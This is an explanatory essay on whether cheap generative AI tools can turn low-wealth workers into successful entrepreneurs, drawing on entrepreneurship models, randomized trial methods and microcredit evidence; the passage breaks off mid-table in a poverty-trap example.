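# Can cheap AI tools turn low-wealth workers into successful entrepreneurs?

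## The claim and how it can be tested

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can write advertisements, draft contracts, build simple websites and answer tax questions, for free or for a monthly fee. New business owners used to pay other people for much of this work or go without it. Many executives, officials and economists therefore expect cheap AI to let people with little money start businesses. Development economists have long tried to help poor people do this with small loans, cash grants and training, and have tested many of these programmes in randomized trials, in which a lottery decides who gets the help. A few researchers now run similar trials with AI.

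### What proponents expect

Jim VandeHei, who runs the news company Axios, makes one of the strongest versions of the claim in *Axios Finish Line* (2026): "The barrier to starting a business isn't capital anymore." He writes that founders used to need a lawyer, an accountant, a developer, a designer and others before launching, and that the expense kept many ideas from becoming businesses. Now, he says, a strong idea and some skill at prompting are enough.

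OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, makes a more careful argument in *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026). It starts from fixed costs, the money an owner must spend before the first sale, however small the business. A founder needs some marketing, accounting and legal skills. Founders with capital can hire people who have these skills, founders with the right relatives or friends can get help from them, and everyone else has to learn the skills themselves. AI supplies a rough version of each skill at low cost, so more people can test an idea before they commit much money to it. OpenAI grants that AI cannot remove the risk of going into business, and it expects a rise in modest businesses more than a wave of fast-growing startups.

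OpenAI backs this with an estimate from *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026) that at least four million people in the United States used the chatbot in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. Kevin Wadman's team drew a random sample of more than 300,000 US users on consumer plans and ran automated classifiers over all their messages from that month. The team counted a user only if a message clearly tied a business to that person or showed them exploring a specific idea for one. Wadman treats four million as a lower bound because the count excludes vague talk of side projects and anyone on a company account. The largest groups of active owners worked in professional and agency services (22%), retail and online shops (21%), and home and trade services (12%).

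The four million figure is solid evidence of how many people use the tool, but much weaker evidence about new businesses, because 71% of those users already ran a business. The rest, just over a million people, were thinking of starting one. Some of them will drop the idea, and others would have gone ahead without a chatbot. Wadman doesn't report how much money the users had, what they earned or how long their businesses lasted.

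Economists outside OpenAI make a similar case. In CBS News' *Want to start a business?*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI with cutting the cost of starting and running a firm. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at Stripe Economics, part of the payments company Stripe, says it helps with business plans, suppliers and official forms. Angela Lee of Columbia Business School recalls paying coders $20,000 for a website in the 1990s, a job that a free tool now does in 20 minutes. But Slok's examples of who benefits are experts in consulting, finance and legal services who leave their firms to compete with them. These people have a well-paid skill to sell, and quite possibly savings.

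### Four claims in one

"AI opens up entrepreneurship" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The entry claim is that more people start businesses. The labour economist Liya Palagashvili (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *AI and the American Workforce* that US applications to start businesses with no sign of hiring plans have risen much faster since early 2024 in the sectors most exposed to AI than in construction and wholesale trade. However, an application is only a request for a tax number, so it is weak evidence that a business has started. In an interview recorded by the Hoover Institution (2026), Palagashvili and the host, Steven Davis, agreed that many freelancers never request one, and Palagashvili added that some who do may close without having done anything.

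The access claim is that AI helps more poor people start businesses. The investor Mark Cuban made a version of it when he called AI a "great" democratizer for disadvantaged young people, who can now consult the best professors and consultants, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban on AI powering new American Dream*. A boom in new firms could leave the poor no better off if well-paid professionals account for it. There is some reason to worry about this, since 43% of US workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high school education or less, according to survey figures cited by Barr (2026) in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI could lower the barriers for people who have a good idea but lack, say, accounting skills, though he also said it was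 too early to know how much it would help.

The survival claim is that the new businesses last. More start-ups don't always lead to more lasting businesses. The Global Entrepreneurship Monitor's *GEM 2025/2026 Global Report*, which draws on a long-running international survey, records early-stage activity at an all-time high, while progress to an established business (at least three and a half years old) has stalled in many economies. In the American part of the same survey, Babson College (2026) found that 18.5% of adults were starting or running a new business and far fewer had a stable one. Any tool that makes starting a business cheaper could widen this gap, because people would also try ideas that higher costs would have ruled out.

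The earnings claim is that owners end up better off than they would have been in a job. A business succeeds for its owner only if it earns them more than the wages they could have made elsewhere, which is their wage alternative. A cleaning business that clears $1,500 a month may survive, but it has made its owner poorer if they gave up a warehouse job at $2,600 a month to run it. Statistics on new firms seldom measure this. The Kauffman Foundation's indicators, a standard American source, track the rate of new entrepreneurs, the share who started out of opportunity, the jobs that startups create and the share of new firms that last a year, but not the owner's income.

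### Which workers, which businesses

Here, a low-wealth worker is someone who lives mainly on wages or casual work and has few savings or assets to invest or pledge for a loan. Wealth and income differ, but people with low incomes usually have little wealth. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*, four in ten adults with incomes under $50,000 said they could not cover a $100 emergency from savings alone. For someone in that position, even a small fixed cost or a single bad month is a serious obstacle.

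A microenterprise is a very small business, usually the owner alone or with a few helpers. Most of the trials in poor countries involve microenterprises such as market stalls, tailors and food sellers. A solo business has no employees besides its owner. The US Census Bureau counted 29.8 million firms without employees, with combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). The average is roughly $57,000 per firm before costs such as materials, fuel and rent, and it includes both consultants and people who sell crafts at weekends.

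Some owners leave a job to pursue an opportunity, while others start a business because they cannot find a job. Economists call these opportunity and necessity entrepreneurs, but disagree about how to tell them apart. One approach is to ask owners why they started. SeAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, quotes the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor's survey item, "to earn a living because jobs are scarce", and cautions that needing a livelihood does not make someone an unwilling owner. Fairlie and Fossen (2019), in *Defining Opportunity versus Necessity Entrepreneurship*, instead classify founders by whether they were unemployed beforehand. This measure is objective and easy to apply to large surveys, but it counts a worker who leaves a miserable job as an opportunity entrepreneur. By this measure, opportunity entry rises in booms and necessity entry rises in slumps, and opportunity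 businesses are more likely to grow, as Fairlie and Fossen (2018) had found in an earlier version of the paper, *Opportunity Versus Necessity Entrepreneurship*.

The distinction matters especially with AI, which could produce both kinds of owner at once. Fossen, McLemore and Sorgner (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Entrepreneurship* and concluded that AI tends to raise necessity entrepreneurship in a region when it automates jobs away, and opportunity entrepreneurship when it changes jobs without displacing people. So a jump in solo businesses could be good news or a result of layoffs. Palagashvili told the senators that federal household surveys cannot show which.

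### How to read a randomized trial

Business owners who pay for AI might do better than owners who don't even if the AI didn't help them. OpenAI's own data show a somewhat similar pattern. People with a business already running make up 67% of entrepreneurial users on the free plan and 81% on the expensive Pro plan. The better tool may help people get businesses going, or people with a working business may have more use for it and the money to pay for it. Comparing users with non-users cannot separate these two explanations.

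A randomized trial can test the claim. Researchers recruit a group of people and randomly choose some to receive an offer of help. The rest, the control group, get nothing or wait their turn. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are similar on average in schooling, savings and ambition, and even in traits that nobody measured. If the group with the offer later has higher profits, by more than luck would explain, the offer caused the increase. The difference between the two groups' mean outcomes is the average effect of the offer.

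Averages can mislead, and in this field they do so often enough that an invented case is worth working through. Two hundred market traders join a trial of an advice app. A lottery gives 100 of them the app and leaves 100 as the control group. A year later their monthly profits look like this:

| Traders in each group | Control group | Group with the app |
|---|---|---|
| 30 lowest earners | $100 | $100 |
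| 60 in the middle | $150 | $120 |
| 10 highest earners | $400 | $580 |
| Mean of all 100 | $160 | $160 |

The average effect is zero, even though the typical trader earns a fifth less with the app than without it and the top ten earn 45% more. To detect such differences, researchers compare traders with and without the app at several points of the profit distribution, such as the median and the 95th percentile, which only the best-earning 5% exceed. Economists speak of heterogeneous returns when the same help does a lot for some people and nothing, or harm, for others. They call the small group with the highest profits the upper tail.

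Readers can't tell from the table who gained, because nobody can observe the same trader both with the app and without it. The table would look the same whether the ten best traders got better or the app lifted ten struggling traders to the top and pulled ten good ones down. To learn who gains, researchers need to sort people by something they measured before the lottery, such as earlier profits or schooling.

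The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around the mean, and in the control group above it is about $83. Researchers often state effects in standard deviations so that they can compare trials across currencies. Here, a gain of $8 a month would be about 0.1 standard deviations. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the trial. For the invented trial, it runs from a loss of about $32 to a gain of about $32, or a fifth of average profit in either direction. A result of "no significant effect" from 200 traders is therefore compatible with either a useful gain or serious harm. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people.

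Then there is take-up, the share of people with an offer who actually use it, which is often well below all of them. The average effect in a trial is normally the effect of the offer, counted over everyone who got one. The effect of use is larger:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share using it in the offer group − share using it in the control group)

If the offer raises mean profit by $10, a quarter of people take it up and nobody in the control group has access, then users gained $40 on average, provided the offer does nothing for people who ignore it. Low take-up also makes the effect harder to detect. At 25%, the average effect of the offer is a quarter of the effect on users, so researchers need about sixteen times the sample they would need with full take-up to detect it as reliably. Trials of AI have an additional problem, because people in the control group can usually open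 a free chatbot on their own phones.

Someone deciding whether to fund a programme needs the effect of the offer, which counts the people who refused it. The effect of use is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use the tool, though it describes the kind of person who accepted the offer.

### Why trials of loans, grants and training bear on AI

So far, few trials have tested AI itself. When Fossen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, most papers were conceptual, and a trial with Kenyan business owners was one of the few experiments. There are many more older trials, and they are relevant because each lowered a barrier that AI is now said to lower.

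Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, name three such barriers in a study of Chinese company registrations: lack of experience, lack of finance and the need for managers and specialists. After ChatGPT's release, areas with more AI expertise saw more first-time founders, fewer shareholders per firm and smaller founding teams, and they infer from this that AI eased all three barriers. Training programmes targeted the lack of experience directly. Loans and grants targeted the credit constraint, the limit on borrowing that stops someone from making a profitable investment, but grants did not have to be repaid.

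The parallel is closest for money, but it is loose even there. A grant gives the owner cash, while AI only removes some startup costs. Cash is more flexible because the owner can spend it on software, stock or a sewing machine. If a decent-sized grant does little for most recipients, it is hard to argue that a tool that only lowers startup costs would help them much financially. If grants work well, it still matters what people bought with them, since a chatbot can replace a copywriter but not a freezer.

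The inference is weaker for training. A course tries to teach an owner to keep accounts, which the owner may soon forget, whereas an AI tool can keep the accounts itself. Poor results from training might therefore be better evidence that adults are hard to teach in a few days than that skill isn't the obstacle. But someone still has to know what to ask the tool for and notice when its answer is wrong. *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship*, a review of experiments for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concludes that the benefit depends on the user's experience and on the task.

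Most of the old trials also relaxed only one barrier at a time, while AI may loosen several together. That could matter a good deal if an owner needs both money and skill before either is useful. Most of the trials took place in poor countries, where the alternative to running a business may be casual day labour. An American warehouse worker gives up a steadier and much larger income to open a shop, so a profit gain that would greatly increase a stallholder's income might not be worth quitting for.

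## How money, skill and AI enter the decision to start a business

Evans and Jovanovic (1989) modeled the choice between a job and a business in *An Estimated Model of Entrepreneurial Choice under Liquidity Constraints*, and economists still build on their model. We can use it to work out what AI would have to change for a low-wealth worker to do better by quitting to start a business.

### Income, wages and the borrowing limit

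In the model, each person has a wage, some wealth and some ability at running a business. A person who puts capital k (stock, tools, a van) into a business can expect it to earn θkᵅ, where θ (theta) is their ability and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before. The owner pays the going interest rate on the capital. A person starts a business if their highest expected profit after interest is more than their wage.

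Evans and Jovanovic assume that lenders will lend people only some proportion of what they already own, so the most anyone can invest is their wealth times a number, λ (lambda). At λ = 1, people can use only their own money. If λ were infinite, wealth wouldn't matter, because anyone with a good plan could find someone to fund it. The economists Joseph Schumpeter and Frank Knight had disagreed about which case is closer to the truth. Schumpeter thought that modern capital markets let entrepreneurs find a capitalist to carry the risk, while Knight thought that entrepreneurs had to carry it themselves.

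Ability multiplies what capital produces in this model, so a more able owner gets more out of each dollar and wants to invest more. The limit therefore hurts people with high ability and little wealth. Someone without much talent for business wants only a small business and can often pay for it.

Evans and Jovanovic estimated λ from survey data on 1,443 white American men, aged 24 to 34, who had jobs in 1976 and some of whom had gone into business by 1978. Their estimate was 1.44, which would let a man with $10,000 invest up to about $14,400. For a man of well above average ability, the best investment was about $8,600. With assets of $5,927, which was typical for the men who started businesses, he fell short of this by only $68. With $3,717, he fell short by $3,250. They estimated that removing the limit would have raised the share of men starting a business over the period from 3.8% to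 5.1%.

Evans and Jovanovic call these numbers merely suggestive. One reason for caution is that they had to drop men who had no net wealth or made no money from their business, the people who matter most in a study of low-wealth owners. They worked with the logarithms of wealth and earnings, which are undefined for zero or negative numbers. Another version of their model implied that removing the limit would raise entry sixfold, which they found implausible.

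Lee (2017), in *On the Relationship between Household Wealth and Entrepreneurship*, added borrowing on credit to the model because many founders have more debts than assets. In Lee's version, household wealth no longer predicts who starts a business, but founders still invest much less than they should. If that is right, a shortage of money does more to keep businesses small than to stop people from opening them.

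### A worker with $10,000

Evans and Jovanovic left out fixed costs, which are the part of the sum that AI most obviously changes. An invented example puts them back. A warehouse worker earns $20,000 a year, has $10,000 in savings and would like to open a shop. The shop would bring in a yearly income of

θ√k − 0.2k − F

The first term is what the shop earns before the cost of capital. The second is that cost, 20 cents a year per dollar of capital for interest and wear. F is the fixed cost, which comes entirely out of that year's income because the model has only one period. Suppose θ is 150, F is $5,000, and lenders will match the worker's savings, so k can be at most $20,000.

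The square root of 20,000 is about 141.4, so the shop earns about $21,200. After paying $4,000 for capital and the $5,000 fixed cost, the worker has about $12,200 left and is much better off in the warehouse.

If AI does the logo, the website and the paperwork, the fixed cost F falls to $1,000 and income rises to about $16,200, which is still too little. Someone with the same ability who can invest as much as they like keeps adding capital until another dollar earns only the 20 cents it costs, which happens at about $140,600. They clear about $23,100 even with the old fixed cost, so they open the shop without AI.

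Suppose next that AI also gives good advice about prices and stock, and that this raises θ by 15%, to 172.5.

| | Income if k is at most $20,000 | Income with no limit on k |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $12,200 | $23,100 |
| AI cuts F to $1,000 | $16,200 | $27,100 |
| AI cuts F and raises θ by 15% | $19,400 | $36,200 |

The worker would still earn $600 less from the shop than from the wage, and so keeps the job. The lower fixed cost is worth $4,000 to both people, but the better advice is worth about $3,200 to the worker and $9,100 to the person who can invest freely. The advice also raises the best size for the shop from $140,600 of capital to about $186,000, which leaves the worker further from it. Demiralp and Francis (2008) point out more generally that an owner's skill can affect earnings directly and can also loosen or tighten the limit on borrowing.

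AI still helps this worker a good deal. For someone with the same job and ability, it cuts the savings needed for the shop to match the wage from about $31,250 to about $10,800. Someone with $11,000 would now start, and so would someone with $10,000 whose job paid $15,000, for whom the fall in F alone would have been enough. The example also slightly understates the benefit of AI, because it leaves out where the money for F comes from. If that money has to come out of the same $20,000, a lower fixed cost also frees $4,000 for stock. Income then rises by about $5,500 instead of $4,000, but it still ends up below $16,000.

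By contrast, savings don't affect the decision when a business needs no capital. Suppose the same worker could sell $24,000 a year of bookkeeping or tutoring from home. With a fixed cost of $5,000, they would clear $19,000 and stay in their job. If the fixed cost fell to $1,000, they would clear $23,000 and start the business.

Outside such businesses, a fixed cost and a borrowing limit can together keep people poor, because they can't invest enough to cover the cost and earn too little to save up for it. Economists call this a poverty trap, and some have since looked for one among small borrowers in Hyderabad, India.

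### Three ways AI could change the sum

AI could lower the fixed cost, replace hired labour or supply skill, and each of these suits a different sort of business.

A lower fixed cost matters most in businesses where startup spending goes to words, designs, software and forms, such as tutoring, bookkeeping, translation and event planning. Cleaners and gardeners may fit too, if they already have basic equipment and mainly need a price list, a contract and a way for customers to find them. A food truck owner spends most of the startup money on the truck, the kitchen and the permits, so a free website barely changes the total.

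Replacing hired labour with AI helps owners who pay others every month for work done on a screen. An online seller who spends $300 a month on someone to write listings and answer customers would clear almost $3,600 more a year with a cheap tool that did this well enough. The seller would also have less money tied up in wages before customers pay. Online shops and small agencies are suited to this, but cafés and removal firms would benefit less because they pay people to cook, serve and carry.

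Supplying skill raises θ, which should most help owners who make many decisions about money already invested in the business. A shopkeeper with full shelves has more to gain from ordering the right goods than one with almost nothing to sell. So in the model, the channel that sounds most promising for unskilled workers helps workers with capital most.

None of the three raises the borrowing limit. Cai and colleagues found that the number of shareholders per firm fell in China, among both small and large firms. In terms of the model, this suggests that founders needed less money, not that they could raise more.

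### The case that AI helps the least skilled most

The optimistic theory is about skill, and its fullest version is in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026). The paper distinguishes three effects a technology can have on a task. It can automate the task, so that no worker is needed, augment workers, making all of them faster, or simplify the task, so that people need less skill to do it well. Economists had mostly modelled the first two. Althoff and Reichardt added simplification because several experiments had found that AI helped less skilled workers more than skilled ones.

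They rate workers' skills and tasks' requirements on the same scale from 1 to 7. Using a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, they estimate that a worker whose skill is one step below what a task requires is 4.3% less productive at it than a qualified worker. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a worker two steps short is about 16% less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, the most common change in their middle scenario for AI progress, the worker who was two steps short becomes about 14% more productive, the worker who was one step short gains between 4 and 5%, and the qualified worker gains nothing.

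Althoff and Reichardt then asked several language models to rate how far AI would automate, augment and simplify each of 19,530 tasks that make up American jobs. They used the ratings in a model in which workers change occupations and wages adjust. In the middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio between the wages of high earners (the 90th percentile) and low earners (the 10th) falls by 24%. When they remove simplification from the model, inequality rises slightly instead. The forecast may be unreliable because it depends on AI's ratings of AI, but it has some independent support. Since 2022, employers have asked for less specialised expertise in advertisements for the occupations that the language models rated easiest to simplify.

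If this theory holds for employees, it should hold even more strongly for people who work alone. An employer can give the accounts to someone good at them, but a solo owner has to handle the accounts, advertising and complaints as well as the actual work, and is probably underqualified for at least one of them. AI that makes a bad bookkeeper adequate removes a weakness that might have made the business fail.

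However, Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge that they model only wages. In their conclusion, they suggest that the low fixed cost of using AI may help small entrepreneurs compete better with large firms, but they don't estimate this. In Stanford's *Lower-skilled workers could earn more in an AI world*, Althoff goes a little further, pointing to the growing number of solo entrepreneurs in the United States as a sign that AI is levelling the playing field. Layoffs could also explain that growth.

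Their result also implies that AI could discourage entrepreneurship, because raising the wages of low-paid workers raises what they give up by leaving a job. If the $20,000 wage rose by the average 28%, to $25,600, the worker who could clear $23,000 by selling services from home would be better off staying employed. That worker would have gained from AI without starting a business, which may be a perfectly good outcome but isn't what people who talk about opening up business ownership have in mind.

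The gains also depend on people using the tools. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting AI, which they infer from how many workers of each education level used it in 2024, the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, though the gap between high and low earners still narrows by 15%. The cost is highest for the slowest learners, at 28% of their output, compared with 22% for the fastest. In the model, employers decide whether adoption is worth the cost, but a solo owner has to make that decision and bear the cost alone.

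The economist Daniel Björkegren makes a related argument about low- and middle-income countries in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*. He points out that fewer than 10% of workers there do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in rich countries. Companies in rich countries are adding AI to the work of managers and professionals they already employ, but a tailor in a town without marketing consultants has no expert for AI to assist. An AI that could write a whole marketing strategy would be more useful to that tailor than one that makes an expert faster. Björkegren imagines small manufacturers getting designs that would once have taken a team of industrial engineers. AI would then be supplying skill that the owner couldn't have afforded, so even a mediocre version might be very useful.

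According to Björkegren, automated systems will probably still need oversight from people with deep expertise, who are scarce in the same places. Reliable electricity and digital records are scarce there too, and AI can't easily advise a shop that keeps no records. The obstacle may also be something other than a lack of intelligence. Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists would do much for smallholder farms, because other things hold farming back. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the biggest reasons businesses don't adopt AI or expand their use of it are lack of information and lack of finance. A shortage of money can therefore limit the use of AI, even though AI was supposed to make money matter less.

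### The case that AI helps good judgement and capital more

The opposing theory starts from complements, which are things people use together. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*, the economist Ajay Agrawal explains them with golf. When clubs get cheaper, more people buy clubs and need balls, so balls become more valuable. AI makes some kinds of thinking cheaper, so whatever people need alongside that thinking should become more valuable. Agrawal thinks a large part of that is human judgement.

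Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, work this out formally. They separate skill at carrying out a task from two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice something worth starting or improving. Payoff judgement is the ability to know what to do with a result once it is there. In their simplest model, a person improves a piece of work again and again until they fail to notice anything else to improve. If they notice something each time with probability γ (gamma), and each improvement is worth M to them, they can expect to gain

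γM / (1 − γ)

If one shop owner notices the next improvement half of the time and another notices it 80% of the time, the formula gives the first owner 1 × M and the second 4 × M. Suppose an AI tool raises M from $100 to $150 by making each improvement easier to carry out. With the same tool at the same price, the first owner gains $50 and the second gains $200.

In this theory, AI substitutes for skill at carrying out work but complements skill at noticing what to do. Agrawal and colleagues show that inequality can then fall at first and rise later. Early tools mostly help people who are bad at carrying out the work. As the tools improve, everyone can carry it out, and people differ only in judgement, which the tools magnify. This pattern requires people to differ a lot in skill at carrying out work relative to how much they differ in judgement. If they differ only in judgement, the gap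 widens from the beginning. Owners probably differ a lot in judgement, since they choose what to sell, where and to whom, while most employees have a manager who decides such things. The experiments that found the biggest gains among less skilled workers may therefore be a poor guide to how AI affects owners.

There is little direct evidence. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to random participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters made clearer arguments with it, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation, which depend more on judgement. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports mixed findings on founders. Cao and Bhatia (2025) found that AI increased entry most among founders without managerial experience or advanced business education, whereas Heller and Asam (2024)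 found that AI raised startup funding more for founders with greater technical or managerial expertise. Both could be true if AI brings more inexperienced people into entrepreneurship but helps experienced founders more once they have started.

Who benefits may also depend on how independently the AI works. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and more knowledgeable people handle the exceptions. In this model, AI that can only assist helps the least knowledgeable most, because it solves problems they would otherwise have to pass on. AI that works on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, presumably because it also competes for the routine work and gives experts a cheap workforce. This result is in tension with Björkegren's hope that full automation could help less educated workers.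 The two may be compatible if Björkegren is thinking of places with few experts to hire, where the tailor would have no marketing plan without an automated one. But a tailor who competes with an expert running a team of AI agents is in a much weaker position.

A lack of capital can still keep workers from starting a business even if the optimists are completely right about skill. Suppose that AI lifts everyone to θ = 172.5 in the shop example, whatever their ability was before. A worker who began at 130 gains almost twice as much as one who began at 150, so AI is a strong substitute for skill here. But if neither can invest more than $20,000, both still clear only $19,400, and neither opens a shop. Among people who are now equally able, the ones with money open shops. AI can therefore close the gap between skilled and unskilled owners while widening the gap between rich and poor ones.

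These calculations hold customers and prices fixed, but cheap AI would change both. Evans and Jovanovic noted that their estimate of entry without a borrowing limit did not account for each owner earning less as more people went into business, which would discourage some from entering. Large firms could also gain from AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that if a firm's cost per extra unit keeps falling as it uses AI agents, for instance because their work generates data that improves them, production will tend to concentrate in a few big firms. The service business that AI made worthwhile is quite exposed to new competition, because AI lowers the fixed cost for every tutor or bookkeeper. If new rivals took an eighth of its $24,000 in sales, its owner would clear $20,000, the same as the warehouse paid.

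## Small loans to poor borrowers

Twenty years ago, many people expected from microcredit what some now expect from AI. Microcredit lenders make small loans, often without collateral, to poor people whom banks turn away. Their supporters believed that the poor had plenty of business ideas and lacked only the money to use them. Muhammad Yunus and Grameen Bank, which he founded in Bangladesh, shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize for this work. By 2017 microloans worldwide were worth more than $102 billion, according to economist Rachael Meager's VoxDev article *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* (2019). Supporters of AI make the same argument about a different obstacle, that many capable people would run good businesses if someone removed the one thing in their way. Economists tested the argument for credit in randomized trials, and the results disappointed most of its supporters.

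### Six trials on four continents

*Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) brought together six of these trials, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. A first loan in the Indian trial was a little over $200, while the average loan in Bosnia was about $1,000. Annual interest rates ranged from about 12% in Ethiopia to about 100% in Mexico.

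In Bosnia, the lender chose borrowers by lottery from applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. In Mongolia, the researchers worked with women who had already said they wanted a loan. In the other four countries, lenders offered loans in randomly chosen villages or neighbourhoods, and only 17% to 31% of people there borrowed, a low share for loans that were supposed to meet a desperate need.

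Households in the places with loans generally invested somewhat more in their businesses or ran somewhat larger ones. Clear gains in profit were rarer, and average household income did not clearly rise in any of the six trials. In Morocco, for example, borrowers earned more from their own farms and animals but did less casual work for wages, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman describe the overall effects as positive but modest.

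They also warned that the trials had limited statistical power, so they could easily have missed gains large enough to matter. Low take-up is a big reason. When only 17% of households borrow, a trial needs about 35 times as many households to detect the same effect on borrowers as it would if everyone borrowed.

### What the trials show together

When trials disagree, loans may really do more in some places than in others, or luck may have pushed some results up and others down. Meager separated these two explanations by pooling household data from the six trials and a seventh from the Philippines. She assumed that each place had its own true effect, and that the true effects were scattered around a common average. The result of each trial is then the true effect in that place plus some luck. Her model estimates the average, the scatter and the effect in each place together, and it moves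 the least reliable results furthest towards the average. In a simplified version,

best estimate for a place = w × its own result + (1 − w) × the common average

where w = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²). Here σ (sigma) measures how much the true effects vary between places, and s measures how far luck typically shifts the result of that trial. Suppose researchers measure a gain of $30 a month in one country, the common average is $5, σ is $10 and s is $20. Then w is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2, and the best estimate for that country is $10.

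Meager found that luck accounted for about 60% of the variation between trials. Across all seven trials, access to loans improved outcomes such as profit and spending by around 7% of the control group's average, but there was a reasonable chance that the true effect was zero. Households with no business experience often gained nothing. Experienced households gained more on average, but their results varied more from place to place. She found little evidence that loans harmed borrowers, as some critics had feared.

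However, averages are a poor summary of profits. A single household that makes a profit of $50,000 a month raises the mean of a thousand households by $50, so an average can depend heavily on whether that household is in the treatment or control group. *Aggregating distributional treatment effects* (Meager, 2022) therefore estimates the effect of loans at each point of the profit distribution. Some households lose money, many make exactly zero because they have no business, and others make profits that range from a few dollars to very large sums. The model handles these groups separately, estimates how loans changed each of them in each trial, and then pools the trials much as before.

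The effect of small loans was almost exactly zero from the 5th percentile to the 75th. Above that, the gains were large but uncertain, particularly among households with business experience.

Much of the zero in Meager's result is there because most of these households had no business. In the Indian trial, only 31% of control households had one six years after the trial began, so the median household made no business profit with or without loans. Most of the owners are near the top of the distribution, where the gains are, so the result doesn't show that the typical owner borrowed without benefit. It also provides little evidence about which owners gained.

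### Hyderabad after six years

The Indian trial, in Hyderabad, gives better evidence on who gained. Researchers sorted 104 neighbourhoods into matched pairs and picked one from each pair by lottery. The lender Spandana began opening in those 52 in 2006 and entered the rest in 2008. In October 2010, the state government barred microlenders from making new loans or approaching clients for repayment, and almost all borrowers stopped paying. *Can Microfinance Unlock a Poverty Trap for Some Entrepreneurs?* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) uses a survey of 5,744 households from 2012, when nobody could get microcredit any more. It compares neighbourhoods that had had microcredit for about four years with those that had had it for about two.

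In the early surveys, loans led households to start more businesses without detectably raising average profits. By 2012, average profits were higher in the neighbourhoods with longer access, but almost all of the gain went to the 30% of households that already had a business before microcredit arrived. Their businesses had 35% more assets, about twice the revenue and 28% more profit than similar businesses in the control neighbourhoods. The extra profit was 1,268 rupees (roughly $24) a month, and the clearest gains were between about the 75th and 95th percentiles. The other 70% of households had no significant gain in assets, revenue or profit, but they don't seem to have lost anything.

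There is some reason to be cautious about the size of the gains. In the first two years, Spandana raised the share of households with a recent microloan by only 11 percentage points, from 26%. If all of the extra profit had gone to the extra borrowers, each would have gained nearly 12,000 rupees a month, more than twice what the average existing owner in the control neighbourhoods earned. Part of the gain probably came from households that would have borrowed anyway but could now borrow more, and for longer. Some may also have come from sales taken from competitors. The researchers checked whether owners had simply profited from debts they never repaid, but the difference in unpaid debt between the two groups was only about 470 rupees per household, and borrowers who escaped larger debts did no better in 2012.

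Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether the businesses that existed only because of the loans were as good as the others. Young businesses tend to be weaker than old ones, so the researchers had to compare businesses of the same age. Spandana opened its branches at different times between April 2006 and April 2007, so some households started businesses that year before their neighbourhood had a branch, and others started them after. The researchers compared both groups with businesses that opened at the same time in the matched control neighbourhoods. Businesses started before the branch opened scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than their counterparts on an index of business results. Those started after it opened scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, though this could have been chance.

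The researchers estimate that 18% of the businesses that opened after the branch would not have existed without it. They assume that loans helped the other 82% by the usual 0.15 and did nothing for the extra ones, and that the overall difference from the control group was really zero. The quality gap x then has to satisfy

0 = 0.82 × 0.15 + 0.18x

which makes x about −0.68. The extra businesses were therefore about two thirds of a standard deviation worse than the others. If we use the measured difference of −0.18 instead of zero, the gap grows to about −1.7. Neither number is precise, but both suggest that easier credit drew in people who had been right to stay out. Cheap AI could do the same.

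Poverty mattered as well as experience. The researchers had records of wealth from before the trial for 481 households. When they weighted the existing business owners to be as poor as the other households, the owners' extra gain in business capital fell by almost half, from about 11,600 rupees to about 6,100. But when they weighted the other households to be as wealthy as the owners, those households did no better than they had without the weighting, so money did not make up for whatever the owners had that the others lacked.

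### Why a loan could free some owners from poverty

VoxDev's *Can microfinance unlock the poverty trap for some entrepreneurs?* (2020) offers an explanation for why two extra years of credit would still matter after everyone had lost it. It uses the example of a woman who wants to make clothes. If she starts without enough money for a sewing machine, she sews by hand and never earns enough to save for one, but if she can buy the machine at the start, her business can grow.

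In the model, K is the money an able owner puts into the business for a year. A simple method brings in 45K⁰·⁴ rupees, which rises quickly at first and then flattens out, so it isn't worth investing more than about 650 rupees. A better method brings in K − 7,900 rupees. It earns nothing until K exceeds the fixed cost of 7,900 rupees, but each rupee after that brings in another, however large the business becomes. With either method, the owner spends 40% of K on things like wages and materials and still has the other 60% at the end of the year. When microcredit is available, owners can borrow up to 12,000 rupees at 25% interest.

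The table shows how much money three able owners would have after a year under these estimates, before they spend any of it. They keep any money they don't invest as cash.

| Own money at the start (rupees) | Simple method | Better method without a loan | Better method with a 12,000-rupee loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,340 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
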